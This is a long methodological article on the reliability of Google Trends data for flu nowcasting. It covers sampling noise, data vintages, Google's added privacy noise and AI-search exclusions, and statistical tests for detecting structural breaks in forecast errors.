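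Sampling can't explain everything in the German data. In hourly figures for three days in April 2020, "sofa" was zero for every hour in all 35 requests for each day. The two less popular words had nonzero values, so something other than low search volume must have caused the zeros.

Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies that used Google Trends and found that the large majority did not consider whether their data were reliable across samples.

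### What averaging can remove

The usual remedy is to download the same series on several days and average the results. If the chance errors in m downloads are independent, averaging divides the typical error by √m.

Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, show that averaging repeated downloads of the same Google Trends data makes the figures more consistent. Single downloads of US searches for "GDP growth" had correlations of only 0.52 to 0.66 with one another, but the average of seven downloads had a correlation of 0.95 with the average of seven others. For Brazil, averaging raised the correlation from around 0.5 to 0.92.

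They also estimated daily cases of severe acute respiratory syndrome in Brazil in 2020 from searches about COVID-19. The typical error ranged from 901 to 1,341 cases across eight separate downloads, and was 889 when all eight were averaged. For deaths, the error was 149 with the average, 144 with the best single download and 175 with the worst. Averaging mainly protects against getting a bad download by chance, which a researcher with only one download cannot recognize.

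Repeated sampling of Google's search data has practical limits for nowcasting. Google stores its answers for 24 hours, according to Djorno and colleagues, so the same request made twice in a day returns the same numbers. Collecting 20 samples therefore takes nearly three weeks, by which time the CDC has published the official flu figure.

Averaging also narrows the range. In Cebrián and Domenech's simulation of an unpopular term, values ran from 18 to 100 in a single download and from 27 to 81 in the average of 20. The highest week in each download is set to 100, and which week is highest varies by chance between downloads. A forecaster who fits a model to averaged history and then enters this week's value from a single download is therefore mixing two scales.

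A change in how Google collects the data affects every download equally, so averaging downloads does not remove its effect. For example, if a new method raises the published search share by 10% and chance adds a typical error of 12% to each download, averaging many downloads reduces the chance error but leaves the 10% increase.

| Downloads averaged | Typical chance error | Error from Google's change |
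|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 6% | 10% |
| 20 | 3% | 10% |

A 10% jump in one download could easily be noise. Across 20 downloads, it looks like a real increase in flu searches, and the model raises its estimate from 2.0% to 2.2% with more apparent certainty. Finding out that the jump came from Google requires other evidence, such as control queries, which are searches unrelated to flu.

### Why old downloads matter

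Researchers usually judge a nowcasting model with a backtest, in which they run it on past weeks and compare its estimates with the official figures. The test is fair only if the model gets the vintage of the data that a forecaster would have had at the time, meaning the series as it stood then.

A single download made today does not give the version of the data that was available in any past week, because Google has scaled it to a peak that may have come later and has drawn a new sample using its current methods.

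Google Trends lets users choose an end date in the past, and Medeiros and Pires describe this as a way to recreate what a real-time forecaster would have seen. They requested data on US searches for "refined petroleum" over three ten-year periods, ending in January, February and March 2014. The three series should have been nearly identical, since no new peak appeared in the added months, but the correlations between them were 0.01 to 0.27. For "US inflation", a more popular search term, the correlations were 0.44 to 0.64.

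Choosing an old end date removes the later peaks, but the rest of the data still comes from Google's current system, so only copies saved at the time are true vintages. Myburgh's two downloads both ended in the same week of May 2022, but the one requested in late July contained 2022 figures that no forecaster had seen in May.

The resulting error can make a model look better or worse than it was. A better sample applied to past data would let a model do well in a backtest on figures that were much noisier when first published. The extra zeros of 2024 could have the opposite effect, because a backtest on data downloaded that spring would lack many values that forecasters could use a few months earlier. The CDC also revises its flu percentages, so they need the same care.

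### Added noise

Google describes its methods in the Google Trends FAQ, which it occasionally rewrites. The table compares three versions.

| Subject | September 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that AI Mode and AI Overviews make internally | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded |
| Statistical noise added for privacy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Described |
| Automated searches | Google may keep them in the data | Google may keep them in the data | Google keeps them only "in rare cases" |

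Google was adding noise at least seven months before the July 2026 version described it, and possibly much earlier. According to Silk's article, Google told the Australian Associated Press in December 2025 that it deliberately adds or removes small variations to protect users' privacy. A reader who had only the April and July 2026 versions might wrongly conclude that the noise began between them. Similarly, the line about AI searches, which Google added between September 2025 and April 2026, does not show when the exclusion began.

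After the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney on December 14, 2025, social media users shared charts that seemed to show people in Israel, Iran and the United States searching for one attacker's name before it happened. Google replied that such spikes may not reflect any searches. The figures are rescaled so that the highest value in the period becomes 100, and when almost nobody searches for a name, that value can be pure noise.

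Google says the noise is always present but most noticeable for terms with little or no search interest. It should hardly affect a national series for "flu". A model that uses searches for rare symptoms in small states is more affected, and an increase in the noise would look like a sudden loss of accuracy.

Google does not say whether it adds new noise to each day's data or the same noise to a given week every time. Averaging several downloads reduces new noise, just as it reduces sampling error, but it does not reduce fixed noise, because every download contains the same error. Designers of privacy systems have a reason to prefer fixed noise, since anyone could average out new noise by requesting the data often enough.

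### Searches made by AI

To answer a question in AI Mode or produce an AI Overview, Google's systems run their own searches, which Google leaves out of Google Trends. Counting them could distort the figures considerably. Suppose people make a million searches, 700 of them for flu, and Google's systems make another 100,000 on other subjects. Flu's share of searches is 0.064% if the internal searches are counted and 0.070% if they are left out. If Google had once counted such searches and then stopped, the share would have risen by 10% with no change in what people typed. It is unclear whether Google ever counted them.

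In May 2026, the public Google Trends site still left out the questions that people themselves type into AI Mode. In the July list of questions and answers, Google says only that Trends reflects "searches people make on Google every day", which leaves unclear whether the public index now includes them. Google does have data on these questions, and its *AI Mode U.S. Insights* cites "Trends data" for the finding that brainstorming questions grew 30% faster than AI Mode queries overall.

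Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google Trends*, concludes that because the index excludes internal searches, it measures what people type and leaves out machine traffic. If the index still omits AI Mode questions, it measures only part of what people type, and that part shrinks as people move to AI Mode.

Adding the missing AI Mode questions would also create a break in the data. In the October figures that Goodwin reported, AI Mode made up 6.8% of searches. If Google began to count these searches and none matched the wording that a flu model tracks, the model's estimate would fall from 2.0% to 1.9%. If they matched twice as often as ordinary searches, it would rise to 2.1%. These errors are small for now but would grow with AI Mode's share.

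### Automated searches and manipulation

Some Google searches also come from programs, such as rank trackers, which repeat the same searches to record where websites appear in the results. Google says that it filters out the vast majority of irregular activity but sometimes keeps such searches in Google Trends, because removing them would show the people responsible that they had been detected. The July 2026 version of Google's page adds the word "rare" to its description of these exceptions. Google may be filtering more than it used to, or it may only have changed the wording.

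*Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* (Montti, 2026) suggests that Google may now also be feeding some of these programs false results to deter companies from collecting its pages for AI. This would fit the same policy of not letting operators know that Google has detected their programs, but it doesn't show whether the programs' searches reach the Trends index.

A steady amount of automated searching would do little harm to a model fitted to data that include it, but a change in the amount can cause errors. A company that starts tracking thousands of health terms could raise those terms' search shares, and the shares would fall again if Google began to filter out the company's searches.

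Someone could also try to change the figures deliberately, which would be easiest in small places. In a town with 100,000 searches a week, 70 of them for flu, another 35 fake flu searches would raise flu's share of searches by half and the model's estimate from 2.0% to 3.0%. In a country with a billion searches a week, the same effect would take 350,000 fake searches. Google removes searches that the same person repeats within a short time, so the fake searches would have to appear to come from many people.

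## Detecting a break from forecast errors

When the official figure for a week comes out, a forecaster can subtract it from the search-based estimate to get the forecast error, which is positive when the estimate was too high. A break changes the pattern of these errors, and a forecaster can look for the change by counting the positive errors or running formal tests. But a flu model that overestimated last week will probably overestimate this week even without a break, so a run of similar errors is weaker evidence of a break than it seems.

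### Counting the signs

A sound model should overestimate about as often as it underestimates. Google Flu Trends overestimated in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. If each week were an independent coin toss, the expected count would be 54, with a standard deviation of √108 ÷ 2, or 5.2. A count of 100 is almost nine standard deviations higher, and the chance of at least that many would be about one in 10²¹.

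The real chance is much larger because the weeks were not independent. In the five weeks from December 23, 2012, Google's errors were 1.8, 4.0, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.2 percentage points, all positive. Whatever inflated the estimate at Christmas was still doing so in January, so the five positive errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (Cai, 2021) proves that a sign test raises too many false alarms when normally distributed data are positively correlated, even if only two of the observations are correlated.

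A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each error equals the previous week's error times ρ, plus new random noise with a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the number of plus signs in n weeks is then

√(n/4) × √(1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) × (2/π) × arcsin(ρᵏ))

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. With ρ = 0 it reduces to the coin-toss value.

| Correlation between neighbouring errors (ρ) | Standard deviation of the count | Distance of 100 from the expected 54 | Independent weeks with the same information |
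|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 8.9 standard deviations | 108 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 24.7 | 1.9 | 5 |

A count of 100 would still be unusual for a working model at a correlation of 0.9, but at 0.95 the model would narrowly pass an ordinary 5% test. ρ should be estimated from a period when the model worked, because a gradual slide into overestimation also makes neighbouring errors alike. The 108 weeks also begin where the run of high estimates began, and picking the window after seeing the errors makes the count look more surprising than it is.

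### Correlation, seasons and a baseline

The correlation between one week's error and the next (ρ) is worth checking in its own right, because it can be used to improve the forecast. Over 108 weeks, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.19 (2 ÷ √108). Lazer and colleagues found that each week's error in Google Flu Trends helped to predict the next one, so the forecasts could have been better, though this doesn't prove a break. If ρ is 0.9 and the last known error was 3 points, the forecaster can expect an error of 2.7 points a week later and subtract it. If the official figures are two weeks old, the expected error is 0.9² × 3, or about 2.4 points.

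Lazer and colleagues also found that the direction and size of the errors varied with the time of year. A forecaster can check for this by averaging the errors for each month, both in percentage points and as a percentage of the official figure. An estimate that is always a fifth too high is off by 0.2 points when flu-like illness makes up 1% of doctor visits and by 1 point when it makes up 5%. The error looks seasonal in points, even though it is the same percentage of the official figure all year. The 108 weeks of data contain only two Januaries, so a monthly average can easily reflect one odd winter.

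Comparing the search-based model with a baseline forecast made only from past official figures helps distinguish a change in searching from an erratic flu season, because an erratic season makes both models worse and a change in searching affects only the search-based one. Google's flu estimates had larger errors on average than such a baseline, and Lazer and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The usual test averages the weekly difference between the two models' absolute errors and divides it by a standard error that allows for correlation between weeks. A few extreme weeks can dominate that average, so it helps to repeat the comparison without them.

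Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that a break in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. If fewer clinics report to the CDC, its figures become noisier and the errors grow, even though people search as before. And if two coefficients change in opposite directions, the errors may hardly change.

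### Tests on a completed record

The oldest formal test, published by the economist Gregory Chow in 1960, applies when the forecaster already suspects a date, such as Google's introduction of suggested searches in June 2011. The forecaster fits one regression to the whole record, then separate regressions to the weeks before and after the date. If nothing changed, splitting the record should improve the fit only slightly. With R for the sum of squared errors of the single regression, R₁ and R₂ for those of the two separate ones, n weeks and k coefficients,

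F = [(R − R₁ − R₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(R₁ + R₂) ÷ (n − 2k)]

For example, suppose the flu regression, which has two coefficients, covers 104 weeks. If R is 12.0, R₁ is 4.5 and R₂ is 5.5, then F is (2 ÷ 2) ÷ (10 ÷ 100), or 10. If there were no break, F would exceed about 3.1 only 5% of the time, so the test finds a break.

The usual threshold for F applies only if the break date was chosen without looking at the errors. Trying every possible date and keeping the one with the largest F requires a higher threshold, about 5.9 for two coefficients if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the record. Both thresholds are too low if the errors are correlated.

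Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for several breaks at unknown dates. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the total squared error

S = Σ over segments j of Σ over weeks t in segment j of (yₜ − xₜ′βⱼ)²

where yₜ is the official figure, xₜ holds a constant and the search data, and βⱼ holds the coefficients for segment j. An extra break always lowers S, so the forecaster accepts one only if it lowers S by more than chance would.

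Each segment must be long enough to fit a regression. Tests of this kind typically need 10% to 15% of the record to lie after the break (Groen, Kapetanios and Price, 2009, *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*). With ten years of weekly data, that is 52 to 78 weeks. The method can therefore date a break in Google Flu Trends years later, but it can't detect the break during the winter when it happens.

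Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, applied a related method to website traffic, without a forecasting model. They took the log of daily visits to 30 newspaper sites, removed weekly and seasonal patterns, and used an algorithm that added breaks as long as each improved the fit by more than a set penalty. It placed the major breaks in early 2023, after which visits declined. Removing seasonal patterns first is just as important for flu searches, because otherwise the algorithm could report a break every autumn.

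### The cumulative-sum test

Robert Brown, James Durbin and James Evans proposed a test in 1975 that needs no date at all. Each week, the forecaster fits the regression to the earlier weeks only, predicts the new official figure, and scales the miss:

wₜ = (yₜ − xₜ′β̂ₜ₋₁) ÷ √(1 + xₜ′(X′X)⁻¹xₜ)

Here β̂ₜ₋₁ holds the coefficients from the earlier weeks and X holds those weeks' search data. The square root allows for uncertainty in the coefficients. While the relationship is stable, the misses scatter around zero and their sum wanders without direction. After a break they tend to have the same sign, and the sum heads off one way. With T weeks and a standard deviation of σ for the misses, the test finds a break at the 5% level if at any week t

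|w₁ + … + wₜ| ÷ (σ√T) > 0.947 × (1 + 2t/T)

This test often misses breaks. Otto and Breitung (2020) explain in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* that the weeks before a break add only noise to the sum. Suppose a model that estimates only an average runs for 100 weeks, and the official figures shift by one standard deviation in the last 20. The sum then reaches about 18 standard deviations on average, below the week-100 limit of 28 (0.947 × 10 × 3).

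Otto and Breitung's remedy is to add up the forecast errors backwards from the latest week. In the same example, the sum over the last 20 weeks is still about 18, which exceeds the limit of about 13 (0.947 × 10 × 1.4) for a sum of that length. The backward version would therefore usually find a break that the original would usually miss.

Both sums can also miss a break if its effects cancel out. If the slope of the flu regression changes so that estimates run high in winter and low in summer, the sum can return to zero every year. Otto and Breitung handle this by multiplying each forecast error by the search data before summing, which gives winter and summer errors different weights.

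### Looking again every week

A forecaster who tests a live model whenever a new official figure arrives risks a false alarm each time. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Weekly tests on a growing record reuse earlier data, so the chance rises more slowly, but Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that it still approaches 100% if testing never stops.

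Their solution is a limit that rises fast enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm at a chosen level, α, however long the monitoring lasts. The forecaster starts with T weeks in which the model worked and then sums the scaled misses from week T + 1 onward. An alarm follows when

|wₜ₊₁ + … + wₜ| ÷ (σ√T) > √[(t/T) × (ln(t/T) − ln(α²))]

where the sum starts at week T + 1 and ends at the current week, t.

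A test with this guarantee is slow to detect a break. For a model that estimates only an average from 100 weeks of history, with α at 5%, the expected sum crosses the limit about 34 weeks after a shift of one standard deviation. A shift that began in October would go undetected until the following June.

Monitoring several series together can shorten the delay in detecting a break if they break at the same time. Groen and colleagues track a cumulative sum for each series and signal a break when the largest sum crosses a limit adjusted for the number of series. They applied the method to about 80 components of UK retail prices and found a possible break in 2005 that tests on the overall index would have missed, though they call the evidence less than overwhelming. Flu forecasters could monitor the ten US health regions this way, since a change to Google's results page would probably affect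 all of them at about the same time.

### A worked example

Factory inspectors use a different kind of cumulative sum, which goes back to the statistician E. S. Page in the 1950s. It tolerates occasional false alarms in exchange for speed. The forecaster standardises each error by subtracting the usual average error and dividing by the usual standard deviation. Two sums then track errors on the high side and the low side:

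high sum this week = the larger of 0 and (last week's high sum + standardised error − 0.5)

low sum this week = the larger of 0 and (last week's low sum − standardised error − 0.5)

The allowance, here 0.5, is the part of each week's error that the forecaster ignores, and is normally half the shift the forecaster wants to detect. Ordinary errors average less than the allowance, so both sums keep returning to zero. The test signals a break when either sum passes a threshold, here 5.

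Suppose the forecast errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and Google adds a suggestion that raises flu searches by a fifth. The model then estimates 2.4% of doctor visits instead of 2.0%, a shift of one standard deviation. The next table shows the high sum from the week of the change, using invented errors that average about one standard deviation.

| Week after the change | Standardised error | High sum |
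|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 5.3 (alarm) |

The largest error in the table is under two standard deviations, so no single week would cause concern. The sum also gives a rough date and size for the shift. It was last at zero in week 1, which suggests that the shift started in week 2, an estimate that is one week late. To estimate the size, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, divides the final sum by the number of weeks since it was zero, then adds the allowance. This gives 5.3 ÷ 9 + 0.5, or 1.1 standard deviations.

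The alarm comes after an average of 10.4 weeks. If nothing has changed, false alarms come an average of 465 weeks (about nine years) apart. The table gives these averages for other thresholds, taken from *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999).

| Threshold | Average weeks to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Average weeks to detect a shift of 0.5 | Average weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
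| 3 | 6.4 | 17 | 59 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 27 | 168 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 38 | 465 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 51 | 1,277 |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 detects a break four weeks sooner but makes false alarms eight times as frequent. Monitoring ten regions separately at a threshold of 5 would produce a false alarm about every 47 weeks if the regions' forecast errors were independent.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. A false alarm may take an analyst a few days to check, while a missed break can mislead hospitals for a whole winter. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) argue in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy* that the usual tests limit false alarms so tightly that they miss many breakdowns in short records. They propose considering the harm from a missed break when setting the false-alarm rate.

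### Google's errors on the same chart

In Copeland and colleagues' figures, Google Flu Trends' errors before the 2012–13 season averaged 0.30 points in absolute value. If these errors were roughly normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation was about 0.38 points.

The error in the week of December 23, 2012 was then 4.9 standard deviations, and the next week's was 10.6. Starting from zero, the high sum rises to 4.4 and then to 14.4, well past the threshold of 5. CDC would have published the figure for that second week in the first half of January, weeks before *Nature* reported the problem in February. Almost any method would detect errors this large if someone applied it. An even simpler rule, an alarm for any single error above three standard deviations, would have caught the failure a week before the high sum did.

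The worst error of the previous winter, in the week of January 1, 2012, was 1.1 points, or about 3.0 standard deviations. It adds only 2.5 to the high sum, so an alarm would have required several other high weeks nearby. There may well have been enough, since few estimates that winter were too low. If so, Google could have found the problem a year before the press reported it.

Correlation between errors makes these alarms less reliable, as it does the sign count. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length*, a study of a related chart, finds that false alarms become more frequent as the correlation rises. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, sums over many weeks vary about 1.7 times as much as if the errors were independent. By a rough calculation, false alarms at a threshold of 5 would then come less than a year apart, instead of every nine years.

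The forecaster can remove the correlation by charting only the part of each error that last week's error did not predict. But this also removes much of the evidence of a lasting shift, because last week's error partly predicts the shift too. With a correlation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation shrinks to about 0.58, and the average delay in detecting it grows from 10 weeks to nearly 30.

### Testing the accuracy itself

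Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, test whether a model has become less accurate than its past fit would suggest, whatever has happened to its coefficients. For each new week, they calculate a surprise loss:

surprise loss = squared error in the new week − average squared error in the weeks used to fit the model

The test statistic is √n × (average surprise loss) ÷ σ̂, where n is the number of new weeks and σ̂ is a standard error that allows for correlation. A value above 1.645 signals a breakdown at the 5% level. For example, if the average squared error rises from 0.25 in the old data to 0.40 in 50 new weeks, the average surprise loss is 0.15. If σ̂ is 0.6, the statistic is 7.07 × 0.15 ÷ 0.6, or 1.77, which signals a breakdown.

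The test is well suited to flu in that it is less likely than many others to mistake a change in the inputs, such as an exceptionally severe season, for a change in the coefficients. Giacomini and Rossi simulated a model with constant coefficients, using actual US unemployment figures as its input. A competing test found a break every time, while theirs kept its false alarms near the intended rate when the samples were large enough.

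A test based on squared errors is less sensitive to small shifts. A lasting shift of 0.3 standard deviations in the forecast errors raises the average squared error by only 9%. The test also can't distinguish a change in the relationship between searches and official figures from more noise in the official figures.

Even without a break, a fitted model predicts new data less accurately than the data it was fitted to. In a regression with k coefficients fitted to m weeks of data, the squared error is expected to rise by a fraction of about 2k/m, which Giacomini and Rossi subtract. This is 67% for a regression with 100 queries and 300 weeks, but only 0.3% for Ginsberg and colleagues' two-coefficient regression. The formula doesn't account for the 50 million queries they had searched through, so it would greatly understate the overfitting. An overfitted model can therefore fail the test even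 when nothing about searching has changed.

### The probability of a break

Instead of an alarm, Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate the probability of every possible time since the last break, which they call the run length. Each week, a run either grows by one or ends and goes back to zero. If breaks come every λ weeks on average, the chance of an ending in any week is H = 1/λ. The update is

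weight of a run growing from r to r + 1 = old weight of r × p(r) × (1 − H)

weight of a run length of 0 = sum over all r of (old weight of r × p(r) × H)

where p(r) is how likely the new error was, given the errors in the last r weeks. Dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. After a break, long runs predict the new errors badly and lose weight to short ones.

The choice of λ serves as the threshold. If λ is 250 weeks, the odds against a break starting in a particular week are 249 to 1. If the errors then shift by a known amount of one standard deviation, each new week typically multiplies the odds in favour of a break by about 1.65, and the odds become even after 11 weeks. With λ at 52 weeks, this takes eight weeks. The full method also has to estimate the size of the shift, which slows detection, but it can add up the probabilities of neighbouring start dates, which speeds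 it up.

A forecaster can use the estimated probability of a recent break to adjust a forecast, for example by widening the margin of error when that probability reaches 30%. However, Adams and MacKay assume that observations between breaks are independent of one another. When flu forecast errors are correlated, a forecaster using their method can mistake an ordinary run of high estimates for a break.

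### Late and revised official figures

All these methods need official figures, and their delays are measured in observations. The ten observations in the worked example take ten weeks, and CDC's reporting adds about another week. For quarterly GDP, ten observations take two and a half years. Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2022) note in *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data* that early GDP figures can change substantially and that precise ones can take years.

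When forecasts are compared with the first release of official figures, the measured forecast errors include errors in those figures that are later revised. Kandula and Shaman's figures for the seasons other than 2012–13 imply that using CDC's first releases would have raised Google's measured mean squared error from 0.364 to 0.507, if Google's errors and CDC's were independent. The usual standard deviation would then be 18% larger, so a real shift of one original standard deviation would look like 0.85 of the larger one. With a threshold of 5, the average delay in detecting the shift would grow from about 10 weeks to 14.

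The revisions alone can also shift the errors. If clinics that report late see more flu patients, first releases are too low and the newest search estimates look too high, while those for older weeks look fine. A forecaster can avoid this by always using figures of the same age, such as the first release for every week. Mixing final figures for old weeks with first releases for new ones can create a break where the two meet. CDC's wider definition of flu-like illness, used from 2021, also creates a break, which remains whichever release a forecaster uses.

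### Slow changes and breaks that show only in winter

The delays in the worked example assume a sudden shift, but chatbots are changing who searches, and for what, over months or years. Suppose the average error rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week, reaching one standard deviation after 50 weeks. Without random noise, the high sum stays at zero until the average error exceeds the allowance of 0.5, after 25 weeks. It passes the alarm threshold of 5 in week 47, when the average error is already 0.94 standard deviations. After a sudden shift of one standard deviation, it would pass the threshold in week 11. A smaller allowance would catch the slow change sooner but cause more false alarms.

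A break that shows only during the flu season can go undetected. If estimates are one standard deviation too high for eight weeks each winter and normal otherwise, the high sum rises to about 4, falls back to zero over the next eight weeks, and starts again from zero the next winter. The forecaster could fix this by leaving out the summers and joining the winters. The sum would then start the second winter at about 4 and pass 5 in its third week, about a year after the break.

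Even if a forecaster combines winters, there are few to work with. Google Flu Trends ran for only seven, split between four versions of the model. After each revision, the forecaster needs new errors to learn what is normal, and one winter's errors are too few to show whether the next winter's are unusual.

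## Detecting a break before official figures arrive, and finding its cause

Tests on forecast errors have to wait for official figures, and an alarm doesn't identify the cause. A forecaster who sees flu searches jump in January wants to know at once whether more people are ill or whether something else has changed. The search series alone can't settle this. It helps to write the jump as a sum:

change in log(published share) = effect of real behaviour + interface effect + composition effect + collection effect

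The forecaster sees only the total search volume. A 20% rise could come entirely from illness, or from 10% more illness and a new search suggestion that adds another 9%. More weeks of the same series can't separate these causes, because each week is also only a total. A second series can help, but only if the forecaster has good reason to think that some of the four effects would change it differently from the first.

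### Flu searches after COVID-19 emerged

A real change in behaviour can also break the old relationship between searches and illness. Cai and Sousa-Pinto (2022), in *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, used four years of US flu searches to forecast searches for the year after the first confirmed US COVID-19 case, on January 21, 2020. In six of the first 13 weeks, flu searches exceeded the upper limit of the forecast's 95% range. They peaked in the week of March 8, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and the United States declared a national emergency. The CDC's figures for flu-like illness showed no matching spike.

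The rank correlation between flu searches and CDC's figures fell from 0.902 the year before to 0.643. The correlation between flu searches and the share of news stories that mentioned flu changed little, from 0.707 to 0.746. Cai and Sousa-Pinto conclude that news coverage probably affected the searches. The timing of the March peak supports this better than the correlations do, because searches and news were even more closely correlated in 2018–19 (0.878), well before COVID-19. Cai and Sousa-Pinto also acknowledge that the scarcity of flu later in the year may have caused part of the fall in the correlation with CDC's figures.

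From late July to mid-October, searches followed the forecast closely again. In winter, the correlation between forecast and actual searches in Texas was −0.804. The forecast was based on ordinary winters, but CDC's figures also tended to fall below the forecast made for them that year, so the unusual searches may have accurately reflected flu levels. With only the search data, a forecaster could not have known that the spring surge was misleading and the unusual winter pattern probably wasn't.

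### Detectors that look for epidemics

To find outbreaks, epidemiologists apply cumulative sums and similar methods to the disease series itself rather than to forecast errors. In *FluBreaks*, Pervaiz and colleagues (2012) tested 24 versions of eight methods on Google Flu Trends estimates for three US regions from 2003 to 2011. Two epidemiologists marked the real outbreaks on CDC data. The table gives the averages for each type of method.

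| Type of method | Outbreaks detected | Alarms in weeks without an outbreak | Outbreak time covered by alarms | Alarms up to two weeks early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a normal distribution | 96.4% | 11.4% | 16.4% | 36.8% |
| Assumes a Poisson distribution | 98.8% | 17.5% | 60.3% | 55.1% |
| Assumes a negative binomial distribution | 99.0% | 28.3% | 71.3% | 75.8% |
| Compares with the same weeks of past years | 64.0% | 3.3% | 30.8% | 22.3% |

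The Poisson and negative binomial distributions describe counts, and the negative binomial allows for more variation. Methods based on these distributions gave the most early warnings but also raised alarms in more than a quarter of the weeks without an outbreak. The methods in the first row compared each week with the previous few, so the start of an outbreak soon raised the baseline and the alarm stopped. A forecaster who uses such a short baseline to look for breaks will have the same problem, because a lasting shift soon becomes part of the baseline.

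These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. Google had fitted its model to CDC's figures for many of the same years, and the data end before the worst overestimates. A detector run on the 2012–13 estimates would probably have raised an alarm weeks too early, because it could not have distinguished a surge in searches by worried people from an epidemic.

### Control queries

Dividing the flu share by the share of a control query, a search unrelated to flu, removes the total number of searches:

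(flu searches ÷ all searches) ÷ (control searches ÷ all searches) = flu searches ÷ control searches

If total searches fall but people search for flu and the control as often as before, both shares rise by the same percentage and their ratio doesn't change. A jump in both shares therefore suggests a change in total searches or in Google's data collection.

*A Novel Epidemiological Approach to Geographically Mapping Population Dry Eye Disease* (2020) applies this idea to US searches from 2004 to 2019. It compares total searches for symptoms and treatments, such as "watery eyes" and "eye drops", with total searches for "news", "weather", "sports" and "Google".

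Those controls are popular, but they aren't stable from week to week. *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026) collected more than a year of searches that Google listed as surging, and most of the top ones concerned sport or weather. "Weather" surged 4,439 times across 121 countries. If weather makes up half of the control searches and a storm doubles it, the control total rises by half and the flu ratio falls by a third, with no change in flu. Calculating a separate ratio for each control and taking the median gives some protection.

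Controls from unrelated subjects can also miss a change that affects only health searches. *The Rise of AI Search* found that in the seven countries that already had AI Overviews in 2024, the overviews became 42% more common on health searches by 2025 and 222% more common on shopping searches. "Toothache" is therefore probably a better control for flu than "running shoes". But a control can be too closely related to flu. Searches for asthma peaked along with searches for flu in March 2020, so using "asthma" as a control would have made the flu surge look like a general change in the data.

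Rounding can also make it impossible to compare a rare term with a popular control. Google Trends puts up to five terms on one scale, and West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, points out that a rare term's values can all round to zero.

West's remedy is to link the two terms through others of intermediate popularity. Suppose A is five times as popular as B, and B is five times as popular as C. In a direct comparison with A at 100, C is 4, which could be rounded from anything between 3.5 and 4.5, an error of up to 12.5%. Comparing A with B and then B with C gives two values of 20, each with a rounding error of up to 2.5%, or about 5% combined. A forecaster who needs only the changes over time can avoid the problem by requesting each term separately.

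### Synonyms and the spread of a change

More illness should raise searches for "flu symptoms" and "signs of flu" by about the same percentage, so the ratio between them should stay steady. If autocomplete starts to favour one wording, the ratio changes. But a change that raises both by the same percentage doesn't affect the ratio, and the ratio can also shift because people change their wording on their own. Hölzl and colleagues note that someone interested in the pandemic might search for "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic", so a researcher who follows only one of these terms can mistake a change of words for a change of interest.

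A forecaster who tracks fifty terms instead of two can compare each term's movement with its movement in earlier flu seasons. A new search suggestion should affect a few wordings, while a new sampling method should also move terms unrelated to illness. For example, Google's 2022 change to its data collection affected hundreds of topics.

But a real event can also affect many terms and places at once. In Cai and Sousa-Pinto's data, combined searches for cough, fever, sore throat and difficulty breathing left their forecast range in the same six weeks as searches for flu. In the four largest states, flu searches were outside the range for five to ten of the first 13 weeks. News reaches every state at about the same time, as a change to Google's pages might, so a simultaneous jump doesn't show that Google caused it.

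### Another search engine or another kind of data

If flu searches rise on Google but stay level on Bing, a change at Google becomes more likely. *Accurate Measures of Vaccination and Concerns of Vaccine Holdouts* (2023) compares 30 common vaccine searches on the two engines and reports a strong correlation over time for all but one. The exception, "covid vaccine near me", had unusual peaks on Google. The study suggests that Google may have normalised that query differently, but a prominent suggestion on Google's pages could also have produced them. For earlier COVID-19 searches, the study cites correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 between the engines.

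A high correlation between Google's and Bing's figures doesn't rule out a break. If Google's figures rose by a fifth halfway through a year with a large flu wave, the two series could still be highly correlated. The forecaster should also plot the ratio of the two series and look for a step.

Google's and Bing's results differ considerably, so a change in Google's ranking is less likely to appear on Bing too. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the two engines' first pages for 100 queries using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top results, and found an average of 0.14. The engines can still introduce similar features at similar times, and Microsoft added AI answers to Bing in 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Search*. People switching from Google to Bing would also move both series, even if interest stayed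 the same. Urman and colleagues recommend also using search data from Yandex in Russia and Naver in South Korea, where those engines are more popular than Google.

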